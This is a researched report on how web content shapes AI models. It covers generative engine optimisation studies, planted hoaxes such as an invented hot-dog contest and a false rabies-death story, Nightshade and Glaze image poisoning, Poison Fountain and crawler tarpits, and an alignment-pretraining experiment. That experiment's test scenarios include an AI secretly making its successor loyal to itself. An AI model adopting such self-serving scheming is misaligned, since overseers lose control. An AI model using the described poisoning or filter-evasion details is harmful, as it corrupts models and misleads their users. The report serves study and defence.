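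Nobody has shown that the sites work. The Washington Examiner tried to get ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to cite them and failed. This informal test checked retrieval on a few occasions and couldn't detect an effect on training. The sites also can't have influenced models whose training data ended before the contract began. Eleven sites with hundreds of pages are tiny next to Pravda, but the contract pays for search ranking as well as text, and a few high-ranking pages might be enough on a narrow subject.

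## Writing to promote products and to shape future models

Companies also want to appear in chatbots' answers, and an industry now sells them ways to do it. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) adapts SEO to chatbots that search the web and then write an answer with links to a few pages. To earn a link, a page has to pass two steps. The search has to fetch it, and the model has to use it:

P(cited) = P(fetched) × P(cited once fetched)

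According to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), a study of the links that chatbots give, the industry mostly recommends changes to the page itself, such as question-and-answer blocks, summary boxes and details about the author. In most experiments, researchers give the page to the model themselves, so they test only how the model uses the page, not whether it would find it.

### The first benchmark

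Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, gave the practice its name. They collected 10,000 questions and the top five Google results for each, and had GPT-3.5 write answers from those five pages. For the 1,000 questions in their test set, they picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again. Their main measure was the page's share of the words in the answer, with less weight for sentences further down. These are some of the results:

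| Change to the page | Page's share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Extra keywords | 17.7% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3% |
| Added citations | 24.6% |
| More fluent prose | 24.7% |
| Added statistics | 25.2% |
| Added quotations | 27.2% |

The rise from 19.3% to 27.2% is a relative gain of 41%, the basis for the paper's headline figure of "up to 40%". Adding extra keywords, an old SEO trick, slightly lowered the share. In a smaller test on Perplexity, a commercial AI search service, quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1%.

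The five shares always add up to 100%, so a page can gain only if others lose. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the share of the page that Google had ranked fifth rose by 115%, and the top page's share fell by 30%. They saw this as good news for small websites.

Some of the added material was dubious. In one of the paper's examples, the rewriting added to an article about robots a claim of "a staggering 70% increase" in their use that was not in the original.

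### Whether rewriting still works

Newer experiments are less encouraging for the industry. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar rewrites on more than 1,900 queries about products, news, debates and general questions, and measured how many places earlier the answer cited a page after the rewrite. Of 54 combinations of method and subject, only three brought a significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

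The order in which the model received the pages mattered much more than changes to their text. For retail products, the best method was adding a summary at the top of the page, which moved a product up by 0.36 places on average. Putting the unchanged page first in the model's input moved the product up by 2.77. Adding statistics, which had worked well in 2023, moved pages down by 0.80 places in answers to debate questions.

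Puerto and colleagues attribute the conflict with the 2023 results to the choice of measure, since an answer can devote more words to a page without citing it any earlier. They also interpret the 2023 scores that account for position as a decline. But those scores, shown in the table above, rose by up to 41%, so the choice of measure can't fully explain the conflict. The newer models may respond less to this kind of rewriting.

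Researchers also found that the benefit shrinks as more sellers use the same method. If ten products compete for ten places, their average place is 5.5 no matter how well sellers write the descriptions.

The best evidence that rewriting can work comes from Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*. They invented 80 brands and put six product pages online for each, with identical specifications and almost identical prices. One page used plain template text, and each of the other five was rewritten using a different method. The researchers gave the six addresses to a chatbot and asked it to rank the products, except that Claude received the text directly, without web access. If the text made no difference, each version would come first 16.7% of the time.

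| Version that came first | ChatGPT | Grok | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain template | 2.5% | 0% | 10.0% | 44.9% |
| CORE | 76.3% | 67.5% | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Best of the other four methods | 10.0% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 41.0% |

CORE adds text to a product description and repeatedly revises that text based on how a model ranks the result. The last rounds of revision used ChatGPT's rankings, so CORE's success on ChatGPT is partly due to being tuned on it. CORE also won on Grok and Gemini, which were not used in the tuning, but Claude usually ranked it last. A seller who optimises for one chatbot may therefore do badly on another.

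The Gemini result is also less reliable than it looks. With equal prices and the pages in random order, CORE came first 82.5% of the time. That fell to 23.8% in a fixed order with CORE's page last, and to 28.8% in a fixed order with its page first. Position alone can hardly explain why both figures are so low, and Kong and colleagues don't give a reason.

All 80 rewrites that added statistics contained numbers that the product's specifications did not support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". The instructions for this method allow hypothetical data, so a seller who follows them may publish false claims, and those claims could end up in future training data.

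Kong and colleagues put their pages on the live web but told the chatbots where to look, so their study does not show whether a chatbot would have found the pages by itself.

### Why sellers can misjudge their own results

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of this research, warns that a simple before-and-after comparison confuses the effect of a rewrite with the randomness of a chatbot's answers. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) shows how serious this can be. The researchers rewrote pages that ChatGPT had fetched but not cited, then asked again with an instruction to fetch the new versions. ChatGPT's citation rate for the rewritten pages was 48%. When the researchers asked again with the original pages, the rate was 39%, although ChatGPT had cited none of them the first time. The rewriting therefore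 added about nine points, not the 48 that a before-and-after comparison would suggest, and with only 160 queries some of that nine-point gain may be chance.

*What Drives AI Citations?* compared pages from the same website, which removes the effect of the site's reputation. The properties of a page explained only 2.8% of the differences in how often ChatGPT cited it. Citation counts were highly repeatable, so most of the other 97% was not noise. Citations followed the chatbot's own search ranking, which agrees with Puerto and colleagues on the importance of ranking. Ordinary SEO may not be enough, though, because the chatbots' searches almost never returned the same pages as Google or Bing, even for Google's Gemini.

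### One invented hot dog contest

A page needs little optimisation if nobody else has written about its subject. In 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It ranked him first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. The others on the list were real reporters who had agreed to take part and people he had made up. In an interview with Scientific American, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he recalls that ChatGPT and Google were repeating his claims as fact within 24 hours.

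Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that Google's Gemini app and its AI Overviews (the summaries above search results) copied Germain's page almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the story. Germain had also invented some traffic officers famous for hula-hooping. His interviewer searched Google for them during the recording, and the AI Overview described two as real.

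By Germain's account, the companies replied that they already knew about the problem and were working on it.

The experiment worked through retrieval, since a search service can index a page within a day, but developers can't collect it, filter it and train a new model on it that quickly. Later changes in the answers also fit retrieval. When Gizmodo repeated the question, Google's AI Overview answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive eating. ChatGPT first made up a different list of champions. When pressed for real information, it called Germain's title a joke or hoax and linked to his page and to reports about it. Nothing in the experiment shows that any model was trained on the page, though Gizmodo suggests that companies had fed it into their models without checking it.

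Germain had found a data void. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take his title with an article about a later contest in Paris, and failed. By then the BBC had published Germain's account and other sites had repeated it. Germain thinks this coverage helped his version, even though the BBC article said the contest was invented. If a future model learns about the contest, it will probably learn that the contest was a hoax, because the reports about the experiment outnumber the original page.

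Companies use the same method for profit. Gizmodo reports that AI answers described a brand of cannabis gummies as "free from side effects", which is untrue, and used press releases to recommend hair transplant clinics and firms that sell gold for retirement accounts. According to the trade publication PPC Land, search specialists had noticed by May 2025 that Google's AI Overviews cited lists in which a company ranked itself best in its field.

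Google counts "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Spam Policies Apply To AI Responses* notes that this wording is new and that common tips for getting a brand into AI Overviews may now break the rules. The rule lets Google drop such pages from its results and answers, but it doesn't apply to other chatbots or remove copies that crawlers have already saved.

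### Reddit threads and product reviews

A company's praise for itself is easy to recognise, so marketers also try to place their message on sites that look independent. *WTF is AI poisoning?*, an explainer from the advertising trade publication Digiday, names Reddit as a favourite place for this. Brands have become more active there and on YouTube, and have published more of their own guides and articles.

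Companies can use the same channels against a competitor. Charlie Marchant, who runs the SEO agency ExposureNinja, told Digiday that a company could pay for forum posts, reviews, comparison pages or sponsored articles that make a rival look worse. Jordan Parkes of the research company ZeroClick Labs thinks competitors can't push a brand down ChatGPT's rankings but "can definitely trash your reputation". Some of his clients respond by joining the threads to correct the record.

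These people have a commercial interest in the subject. An agency that sells protection against attacks gains from fear of them. ZeroClick Labs also estimates that product and service guides account for up to 28% of the sources in AI search answers, which encourages companies to commission more guides. Charlie Terry of the marketing agency CEEK doubts that anyone can place enough posts on enough sites to change a chatbot's answers about an established brand. He recommends that brands invest in their own content and reputation instead, which is work that agencies also sell.

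None of them gives Digiday a documented case in which a rival's campaign changed an answer. Such a case would be hard to prove, because a bad review from a competitor looks much like one from an unhappy customer. The experiments on retrieval suggest that Terry is right about famous brands, which thousands of pages discuss, and that Marchant's warning is more realistic for a small company with three reviews.

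### What a lasting effect would take

Reddit posts or "best of" lists can influence a chatbot through training only if enough of them get through crawling and curation and their effect survives post-training. A user also has to ask a question that the chatbot answers from training rather than from a web search.

Writers can realistically get their pages into a training corpus. Consultants in generative engine optimisation (GEO) recommend a question-and-answer format, which some quality classifiers also favour. A page written for retrieval may therefore do well when training data is filtered, even if its author didn't intend that.

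Making a planted preference survive post-training is harder. Instruction tuning removed most of the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues had planted, but they tested only well-known brands, and the result might differ for an unknown one.

*What Drives AI Citations?* concludes that the brands a chatbot names depend on the model's own knowledge as well as on retrieval, so what models learn in training does seem to affect recommendations. This gives marketers a reason to want their text in training data, but it doesn't show that any of them has changed a model. To show that, a researcher would need to ask models trained before and after a campaign about the brand, with search turned off, and rule out that the brand had become better known for other reasons.

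### Writing for future models

Some people openly write about how AI systems should behave, hoping that future models trained on the text will behave that way. They aren't promoting a product. Like data poisoning, this writing is meant to change the model, but the author doesn't hide the purpose, so a developer can decide whether to use the text.

If a prompt introduces the speaker as an AI assistant, a base model predicts what such an assistant would do. It has learned about AI assistants from novels, news and research papers, many of which describe machines that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. The model might behave the same way as a result. The researcher Alex Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in a 2025 essay. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals other than those its developers and users intend.

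Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) and credit Turner's essay, among others, as inspiration. For parts of the experiment they also used hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs, which Aaron Silverbook and a team at Hyperstition had curated.

Researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove most text about AI. For the other two, they added machine-written documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the data. These included imitation news articles, research papers and science fiction. The AIs in the documents chose a misaligned action in one set and an aligned action in the other.

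To test the models, they used 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI has to design its successor and can either follow its developers' goals or secretly make the successor loyal to itself. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The remaining 1,503 had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect goes beyond the examples. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action:

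| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones, and adding them worked better than removing text about AI.

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the test prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with aligned examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Unexpectedly, the model trained on the bad examples was less misaligned after post-training than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier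 to correct in post-training. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted after post-training.

The timing of the good examples mattered too. The misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2% when about 500 million tokens of these examples were included in the last 1% of pretraining, and 13.2% when eleven times as many were spread over all of pretraining.

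### Objections to the experiment

A model that guesses will choose the misaligned action half the time, so the rates of 45% and 51% are both close to chance. They may reflect a small model's trouble with the questions more than a tendency to misbehave. The 9% rate is too low to be guesswork, but it may partly reflect recall, because the added documents described similar situations and the right choice. The results on scenarios without matching documents weaken this objection somewhat. Still, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of scenarios in the same two-choice format, and picking the better of two described actions is much easier than behaving well during a long task with real tools. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures inclinations rather than what a model would do.

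The filtered model's results are also hard to interpret because the blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including neutral and favourable writing about AI. The drop from 45% to 31% therefore doesn't prove that gloomy stories caused the higher rate. Each model comes from a single training run, because one run took about 20,000 hours of high-end chip time.

It is uncertain how much of the benefit would remain in a commercial model. The post-training left out several methods that leading laboratories use, and its safety examples mostly dealt with users who ask for harmful help, not with AIs that deceive their developers. More relevant post-training might achieve the same result without special pretraining. The models trained on aligned examples also scored two to four percentage points lower on average on seven tests of general ability. The aligned examples didn't prevent a known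 failure in which a model trained on one narrow kind of unsafe behaviour misbehaves much more widely.

The biggest difference for someone who writes on the web is that Tice and colleagues put the documents into the training data themselves, so the documents didn't have to be found by a crawler or get past a filter. The full set of aligned examples came to 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly 7.5 million documents at their average length of about 740 tokens. The smaller set added late in training was still about 680,000 documents, and only a developer can decide what a model trains on last. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a 1% share would take about 200 million documents. Tice and colleagues leave open whether larger models need the same share or only a fixed number of documents, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors.

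## Content made to spoil training

Some people publish content meant to harm the models trained on it. Artists do this because image generators imitate their work, site owners because crawlers take their pages without permission, and some opponents of AI because they want the technology to fail. An artist who only wants to prevent imitation has to make their own pictures useless for training, while someone who wants to damage models in general has to get enough harmful content into other people's training data to affect users who may never have heard of the dispute.

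### What artists and site owners object to

*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all professional artists, and 97% expected AI imitation to reduce some artists' job security. Over 95% of the artists posted their work online, and about half of those had removed some of it or expected to. Many objected less to AI art itself than to companies using their pictures without permission or payment. Artists working with the researchers helped distribute the survey, so it may overstate how worried artists are in general.

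Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but a crawler can ignore the request. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) note that larger companies have promised to comply, but that smaller AI companies have no incentive to, and that outsiders cannot reliably check whether a company complies. The researchers see poisoned pictures as a way to make ignoring these requests expensive.

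### How Glaze protects a style

An imitator usually copies a living artist's style by fine-tuning an existing image generator, which means training it a little further on a small set of pictures. Twenty pictures can be enough, and the training takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

Glaze is a program that artists run on their pictures before posting them. It relies on the fact that an image generator doesn't learn from pixels directly. A feature extractor first turns each picture into a list of numbers, and two pictures that look the same to a person can have quite different numbers. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), Glaze chooses a target style that is neither too close to the artist's own nor too far from it, and makes a version of the picture in that style. It then looks for a small change δ to the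 original picture x that minimises

distance( F(x + δ), F(x_T) ), while the visible size of δ stays below p

where F is the feature extractor, x_T is the restyled version and p is the limit on how much the picture may visibly change. The artist posts x + δ, which still looks like x. A generator fine-tuned on several such pictures learns to connect the artist's name with the wrong style.

In the *Glaze* tests, the protection worked more than 92% of the time under normal conditions and more than 85% of the time against countermeasures. Even when only a quarter of an artist's online pictures were protected, 87.2% of the artists who judged the results called the protection successful.

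### How Nightshade damages a model

Glaze protects against fine-tuning on one artist's work, where most of the pictures can carry the protection. It has little effect on a base model that learns from hundreds of millions of pictures by other people. When Shan and colleagues tried to poison base models with it, they needed about 800 pictures per subject, roughly as many as when simply mislabelling pictures.

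Nightshade, which comes from the same group at the University of Chicago, is meant to change the base model for all its users. A Nightshade picture might show a dog and have an accurate caption about a dog, but to a model its features resemble those of a cat. A model that trains on enough of these pairs will draw cats when users ask for dogs. The accurate captions make the pictures hard to filter out. A filter that compares pictures with captions caught 89% of openly mislabelled pictures but only 47% of Nightshade's, at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of clean pairs.

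In the best-known result, Shan and colleagues updated Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image generator, with 100,000 new pictures plus poisoned ones about a single subject. Fewer than 100 poisoned pictures were enough to control what the model drew for that subject, and with 50 it drew the wrong subject 70% to 80% of the time. They attribute this partly to how few pictures there are of any one thing. In a 600-million-picture part of LAION-5B, over 92% of nouns each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of captions. Ordinary pictures of a subject, such as dogs, also vary so much that their effects on the model partly cancel out, while the poisoned ones all push it in the same direction.

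However, the figure applies to an update with 100,000 pictures. When the researchers trained a smaller model from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures they needed grew in proportion to the clean ones, to about 2% of the pictures on the same or a related subject. If that ratio also held for a model trained from scratch on all 600 million pictures, which nobody has tested, an attacker would need far more than 100:

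| Subject | Clean pictures on it or a related subject | Poisoned pictures needed (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 72,000 | 1,400 |
| Anime | 216,000 | 4,300 |
| Dragon | 624,000 | 12,500 |
| Portrait | 19.7 million | 394,000 |

The low dose therefore depends on developers updating existing models instead of training new ones from scratch. Shan and colleagues point out that this is common, and several versions of Stable Diffusion were made this way.

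The damage spread to related words. With 100 poisoned pictures, the attack worked 85% of the time on the target word and 76% of the time on the most closely related words (such as "puppy" for "dog"), but it hardly affected unrelated words. A model trained on 500 poisoned pictures still got the subject wrong 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean ones.

Shan and colleagues also found that many separate attacks could together ruin a model's output for every prompt. After they poisoned 250 subjects with 100 pictures each, the model scored worse overall than an image generator from 2017. The 25,000 poisoned pictures were mixed with 100,000 clean ones, so they made up a fifth of the new training data. Artists downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, so producing that many poisoned pictures is possible, but they would have to make up a similar share of the new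 data a developer used to update a model.

### What happens when trainers adapt

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools against imitators who try to get around them. They took 18 protected pictures by each of ten artists, treated them with simple methods such as enlarging them with standard software, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them. Crowd workers compared the resulting imitations with ones based on unprotected pictures, and those made with the best methods were indistinguishable in quality. Glaze was weaker than its makers had reported even when the imitator made no effort to defeat it and just used a different fine-tuning program.

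The *Glaze* tests used artists as judges, while Hönig and colleagues used members of the public because most artists they approached didn't want to take part in a study that exposed the tools' limits. Artists may notice flaws that other people miss, but Hönig and colleagues reply that an imitation that satisfies ordinary buyers is enough to hurt an artist's business.

They also argue that no tool of this kind can be reliable, because the artist has to act first. Once somebody has downloaded a protected picture, the artist can't change that copy, so an imitator can wait for a method that removes the protection. Glaze's makers responded with a new version that blocks the specific methods in the study, but it can't protect copies that imitators already have.

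Removing the protection has since become easier. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used ordinary image-editing models to remove it from pictures in eight case studies. More capable models did this better, so the problem is likely to grow. Their tests of style protection used Mist, an alternative to Glaze. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Glaze's changes follow patterns that recur from picture to picture, and removal software can target these patterns.

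Neither Hönig and colleagues nor Pleimling and colleagues tested Nightshade, though its users also have to act first. Nightshade may not need to survive every countermeasure to work as a deterrent. Shan and colleagues point out that a developer would have to check millions or billions of pictures, and that an artist whose poisoned pictures are detected and dropped has kept them out of training, which is what robots.txt was supposed to do. *Data Leverage* (2020), which describes ways for the public to put pressure on technology companies, argues more generally that poisoning a company can detect and delete becomes a "data strike", in which people withhold their data. This argument fails if the developer can clean the pictures instead of dropping them, because the model then learns from the artist's work.

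### Tarpits and Poison Fountain

Few people would visit a site full of nonsense, so tools that make text to spoil training usually try to show the nonsense only to crawlers. When one of these tools recognises a crawler, it sends generated pages instead of the real ones.

Crawler tarpits serve content that can spoil training, though their main purpose is to waste the crawler's time and bandwidth. Nepenthes, released in January 2025, generates text with a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word from those that followed the preceding words in a sample of real writing. The phrases sound plausible, but the page as a whole means nothing. Each page links to more pages, and Nepenthes sends them very slowly. Iocaine, released the same month, sits in front of an existing website and sends crawlers pages with titles, strings of words and links, but no article. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth traps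 crawlers in a maze of AI-generated pages.

Zhang and colleagues, the team at the German research centre CISPA that counted anti-AI actions on Reddit, tested how such a maze affects a crawler. On an ordinary test site, their crawler ran out of pages after 395 requests. On a copy of Iocaine with similar pages, it found more than four new addresses per request, and over 5,000 remained unvisited when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. A crawler without a per-site limit would never finish, but Common Crawl has such a limit.

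Poison Fountain is a web service meant to harm the models themselves. For every request, it generates new text and code with deliberate errors, which website owners can pass on to crawlers. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reported on 12 January that the service had launched the week before, though Zhang and colleagues date it to December 2025. On the project's website, its makers cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens humanity and say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous member told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major American AI companies. The member argued that "what's left is weapons" because regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread worldwide.

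The project seems to depend on very few people. Its developer wrote over half of the posts in its Reddit community.

### How much of it reaches a dataset

Opponents of AI disagree about whether content made to spoil training works. In the Reddit threads that Zhang and colleagues examined, 11 claimed that such content gets through training filters and 16 expected the filters to remove it.

To find out, the researchers collected addresses that Reddit users had named as serving generated pages to crawlers. They checked eight of them against Common Crawl's archive from January to June 2026, and read the archived pages to make sure they contained the tools' output. Three of the eight had reached the archive:

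| Source | Times archived | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| Tarpit on a blogger's website | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The archive held another 4,353 documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, which the researchers counted separately because no Reddit post had mentioned them. All the sites in the table belong to people who built the tools. The researchers checked only one independent site with Poison Fountain, and it was not in the archive, so the study has no evidence that ordinary site owners have got Poison Fountain's output into Common Crawl.

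The researchers also searched for the output in FineWeb, which ends in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so they could find only Nepenthes pages. They found one page among the more than 443 million documents that two crawls contributed to FineWeb. This is about what they would expect, because Common Crawl had saved 36 Nepenthes pages in those crawls and FineWeb's filters kept 3.0% of such pages in a separate test.

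### Filters that check form

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, three people checked 322 of Poison Fountain's documents by hand and found errors in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text. One program had two branches swapped, and an article about a baseball game named a team that doesn't exist. The researchers then ran larger samples through public curation pipelines.

The filtering pipeline for StarCoder2, a code model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Filtering hardly changed the share of Poison Fountain's code with errors, which was 65.2% afterwards. The pipeline mostly checks whether a file looks like normal code, and a file with two swapped branches still does. Detecting that mistake would require working out what the program is supposed to do.

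The code result depends on somebody uploading the code to a public repository, because StarCoder2's data comes from repositories, not web pages. The researchers checked only Poison Fountain's code by hand, so we can't compare its error rate with that of ordinary code, which also has bugs.

The results for text depended much more on the pipeline:

| Text | Kept by FineWeb's pipeline | C4 (an older corpus) | *DataComp-LM* |
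|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes | 5.6% to 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The figures for unfiltered pages look low because only 28.1% were in English. If the pipelines keep only English pages, C4's kept about 54% of those (15.3/28.1) and FineWeb's about 31%. C4's pipeline therefore treated Poison Fountain's text much like ordinary English pages, while FineWeb's removed more of it. But most of the removed text broke one formatting rule, which removed an even larger share of real technical documentation.

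The pipelines removed most of the tarpits' text, but partly because of its format. When the researchers built a tarpit, FineWeb's pipeline kept 16.4% of its meaningless text at first, and 91.9% after one trivial change of format.

A learned quality classifier did no better, because it scores how closely a page resembles good examples. The *DataComp-LM* classifier passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2% of real English pages. Poison Fountain mostly imitates technical documentation, which a classifier may score as educational. Other steps in the *DataComp-LM* pipeline still removed nearly all of that text.

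Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on this content, so nobody knows what effect it would have. There are reasons to expect little effect at the current scale. Souly and colleagues' backdoor worked with 250 documents, but those documents repeated one pattern, while Poison Fountain's errors differ from page to page. In Krestnikov's experiments with maths problems, small models mostly withstood errors that varied randomly. Making a model worse in general takes a meaningful share of the corpus, and 14 documents in a half-year of crawls are far less than that.

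### How small a group can change a model

A group can do much more if its members coordinate. In 2023 Moritz Hardt, who also co-wrote *Strategic Classification*, and other researchers developed a theory of algorithmic collective action to work out how large a group has to be to change a model when its members agree on how to alter their own data.

Suppose a job site trains a model to guess people's skills from their CVs. A share α of its users agree to put the same unusual mark in their CVs and to list the same skill, say welding. They succeed if the model then assigns welding to any CV that contains the mark. A model that fits its training data as well as possible picks the skill that most often accompanies the mark, so the group only has to outweigh other users whose CVs already contain it. The success rate is then at least

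1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ × Δ

where ξ is the share of ordinary CVs that contain the mark and Δ, which is never more than 1, measures how far welding lags behind the most common skill in those CVs. Take Δ as 1, the worst case, and suppose 1,000 of a million users join, so that α is 0.001. If the mark appears in only 0.001% of ordinary CVs, the group is guaranteed success at least 99% of the time:

1 − 999 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.99

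If 0.1% of ordinary CVs contain the mark, the formula guarantees almost nothing, because ordinary users with the mark are then as common as members of the group. The group's effect depends on its size relative to the number of those users, as with backdoors, which use rare triggers.

The theory makes several assumptions that favour the group:

- The model fits its training data almost perfectly, and a worse fit weakens the guarantee.
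- Every member follows the plan, and the members' CVs are otherwise typical of the site's users.
- Members can choose the label as well as the mark. If only people who are already welders may list welding, only they can help, and the group has to be larger.
- The company doesn't notice the mark and remove it.

The last assumption is the least likely to hold over time. *Data Leverage* describes poisoning as a contest with a company's data scientists, who can make any technique obsolete by finding a defence against it.

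The theory also suggests why protesters find it harder to spoil a common word than to plant a rare signal. The word "dog" appears in the captions of roughly 600,000 of the 600 million pictures that Shan and colleagues examined, or about 0.1%. According to the formula, protesters would need a similar number of pictures to be sure of changing what the word means to a model. Nightshade needed far fewer in experiments because real training doesn't simply count examples, and consistent pictures have more influence than varied ones. Coordination also helps. Shan and colleagues suggest that Disney could poison pictures of Cinderella on its own and agree with other companies on how to poison pictures of mermaids.

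### Whether it is right

People who defend poisoning usually start with the imbalance of power. They argue that companies took the data without asking, that lawsuits and legislation are slow, and that an individual artist has nothing to bargain with. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) describes poisoning as a rough answer to unequal data ownership, data exploitation and privacy violations. It concludes, "If everyone wants your data, oblige them," though it rejects vigilantism.

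On this view, poisoning is a kind of civil disobedience. The comparison fits Nightshade fairly well. Its makers published their method and informed Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI beforehand, and a developer can avoid the harm by getting permission to use the pictures. It fits Poison Fountain less well, because its makers are anonymous and object to the technology itself, so a company can't satisfy them by paying for data.

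Critics reply that the harm falls on other people. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* sympathises with artists but warns, without giving an example, that poisoning could harm systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often learn from narrower datasets with fewer security checks. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), a study of how poisoned data could mislead AI systems that do scientific research, opposes poisoning "under any circumstances". Its researchers kept their own poisoned datasets off the public internet and behind a password. *Data Leverage* takes the public's side against technology companies but acknowledges that poisoning involves deception and must affect a platform's other users to hurt the company.

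The Reddit community r/poisonAI had the most visible success of 2026. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), it started in January and had 46,000 followers by August. Its members post absurd claims and pretend to believe them. In June, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary showed users a false story the community had spread, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. According to RTVI's *Обманутый пользователями соцсети ИИ "похоронил" Трампа*, a report in Russian, the summary cited a fake local news site that used screenshots from the community. It also cited a real article about an Ohio man who had died of rabies, which didn't mention Trump. DuckDuckGo admitted that users had fooled it and said it had fixed the problem.

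DuckDuckGo's AI almost certainly retrieved the posts rather than learning the claim in training, since the posts gave 7 June as the date of death and Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) covered the false answer on 26 June. The prank therefore doesn't show that the community has changed any model. Krytyka Polityczna's Polish-language article *To głupsze, niż myślisz. Tak manipuluje się twoim chatbotem* compares the prank with Cornell University research finding that as few as thirteen words in a user's post could make an AI agent repeat a manipulated claim.

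Reddit took no action because it considers the community "clearly satire", which is a fair description of posts that few readers would believe. But DuckDuckGo's users saw the claim without the context that showed it was a joke. The prank's defenders can argue that it exposed a weakness that marketers and propagandists already exploit, and that DuckDuckGo was responsible for checking its own answers. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that depending on your perspective, the same technique "might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign". However, a plausible lie about a medicine could spread in the same way.

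Protest that makes a product worse always hurts some customers, as an ordinary strike does. But people affected by a strike know about it, while someone who gets a wrong answer from a poisoned model probably doesn't know the model was poisoned. The companies that protesters most want to hurt can afford the best filters, so smaller developers and public projects are more exposed. The only confirmed page so far was found in FineWeb, an open corpus, but outsiders can't search the closed ones.

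The risk to bystanders also depends on the method. Glaze mainly affects people who fine-tune a model on the artist's own pictures. Plain mislabelling can hurt people who have nothing to do with AI, because a blind person's screen reader would read the false alt text aloud. Shan and colleagues write that false alt text shouldn't generally affect normal users, because browsers show it only when a picture fails to load. Nightshade's captions are accurate, so it doesn't make screen readers read out false descriptions.

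## What dataset builders can do about it

A dataset builder can keep planted text out of documents, drop suspicious documents during curation, or look for damage in the finished model. The early options mostly take few resources but are largely untested, while the later ones take more and don't work reliably.

### Treating comments separately

Filters that score a page and its comments together can let obvious nonsense through. In one of Graf and colleagues' tests, a comment claimed that gravity doesn't exist in Australia, and the text still scored about 300 times the quality filter's threshold. The researchers suggest several changes to the pipeline but haven't measured how well any of them works.

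Dataset builders can have the extraction software remove comments or filter them separately from the rest of the page. Removal would stop this attack wherever the software recognises the comments, and it would affect only the 3.4% of crawled pages that have them. The software should be able to recognise most comments, because 85% of those pages run on WordPress. But removal would also delete useful comments, such as a mechanic's correction below the article on bicycle brakes, and a careless rule could empty whole forums. Separate filters would keep some of the good comments, but a 37-word comment gives a classifier little text to judge.

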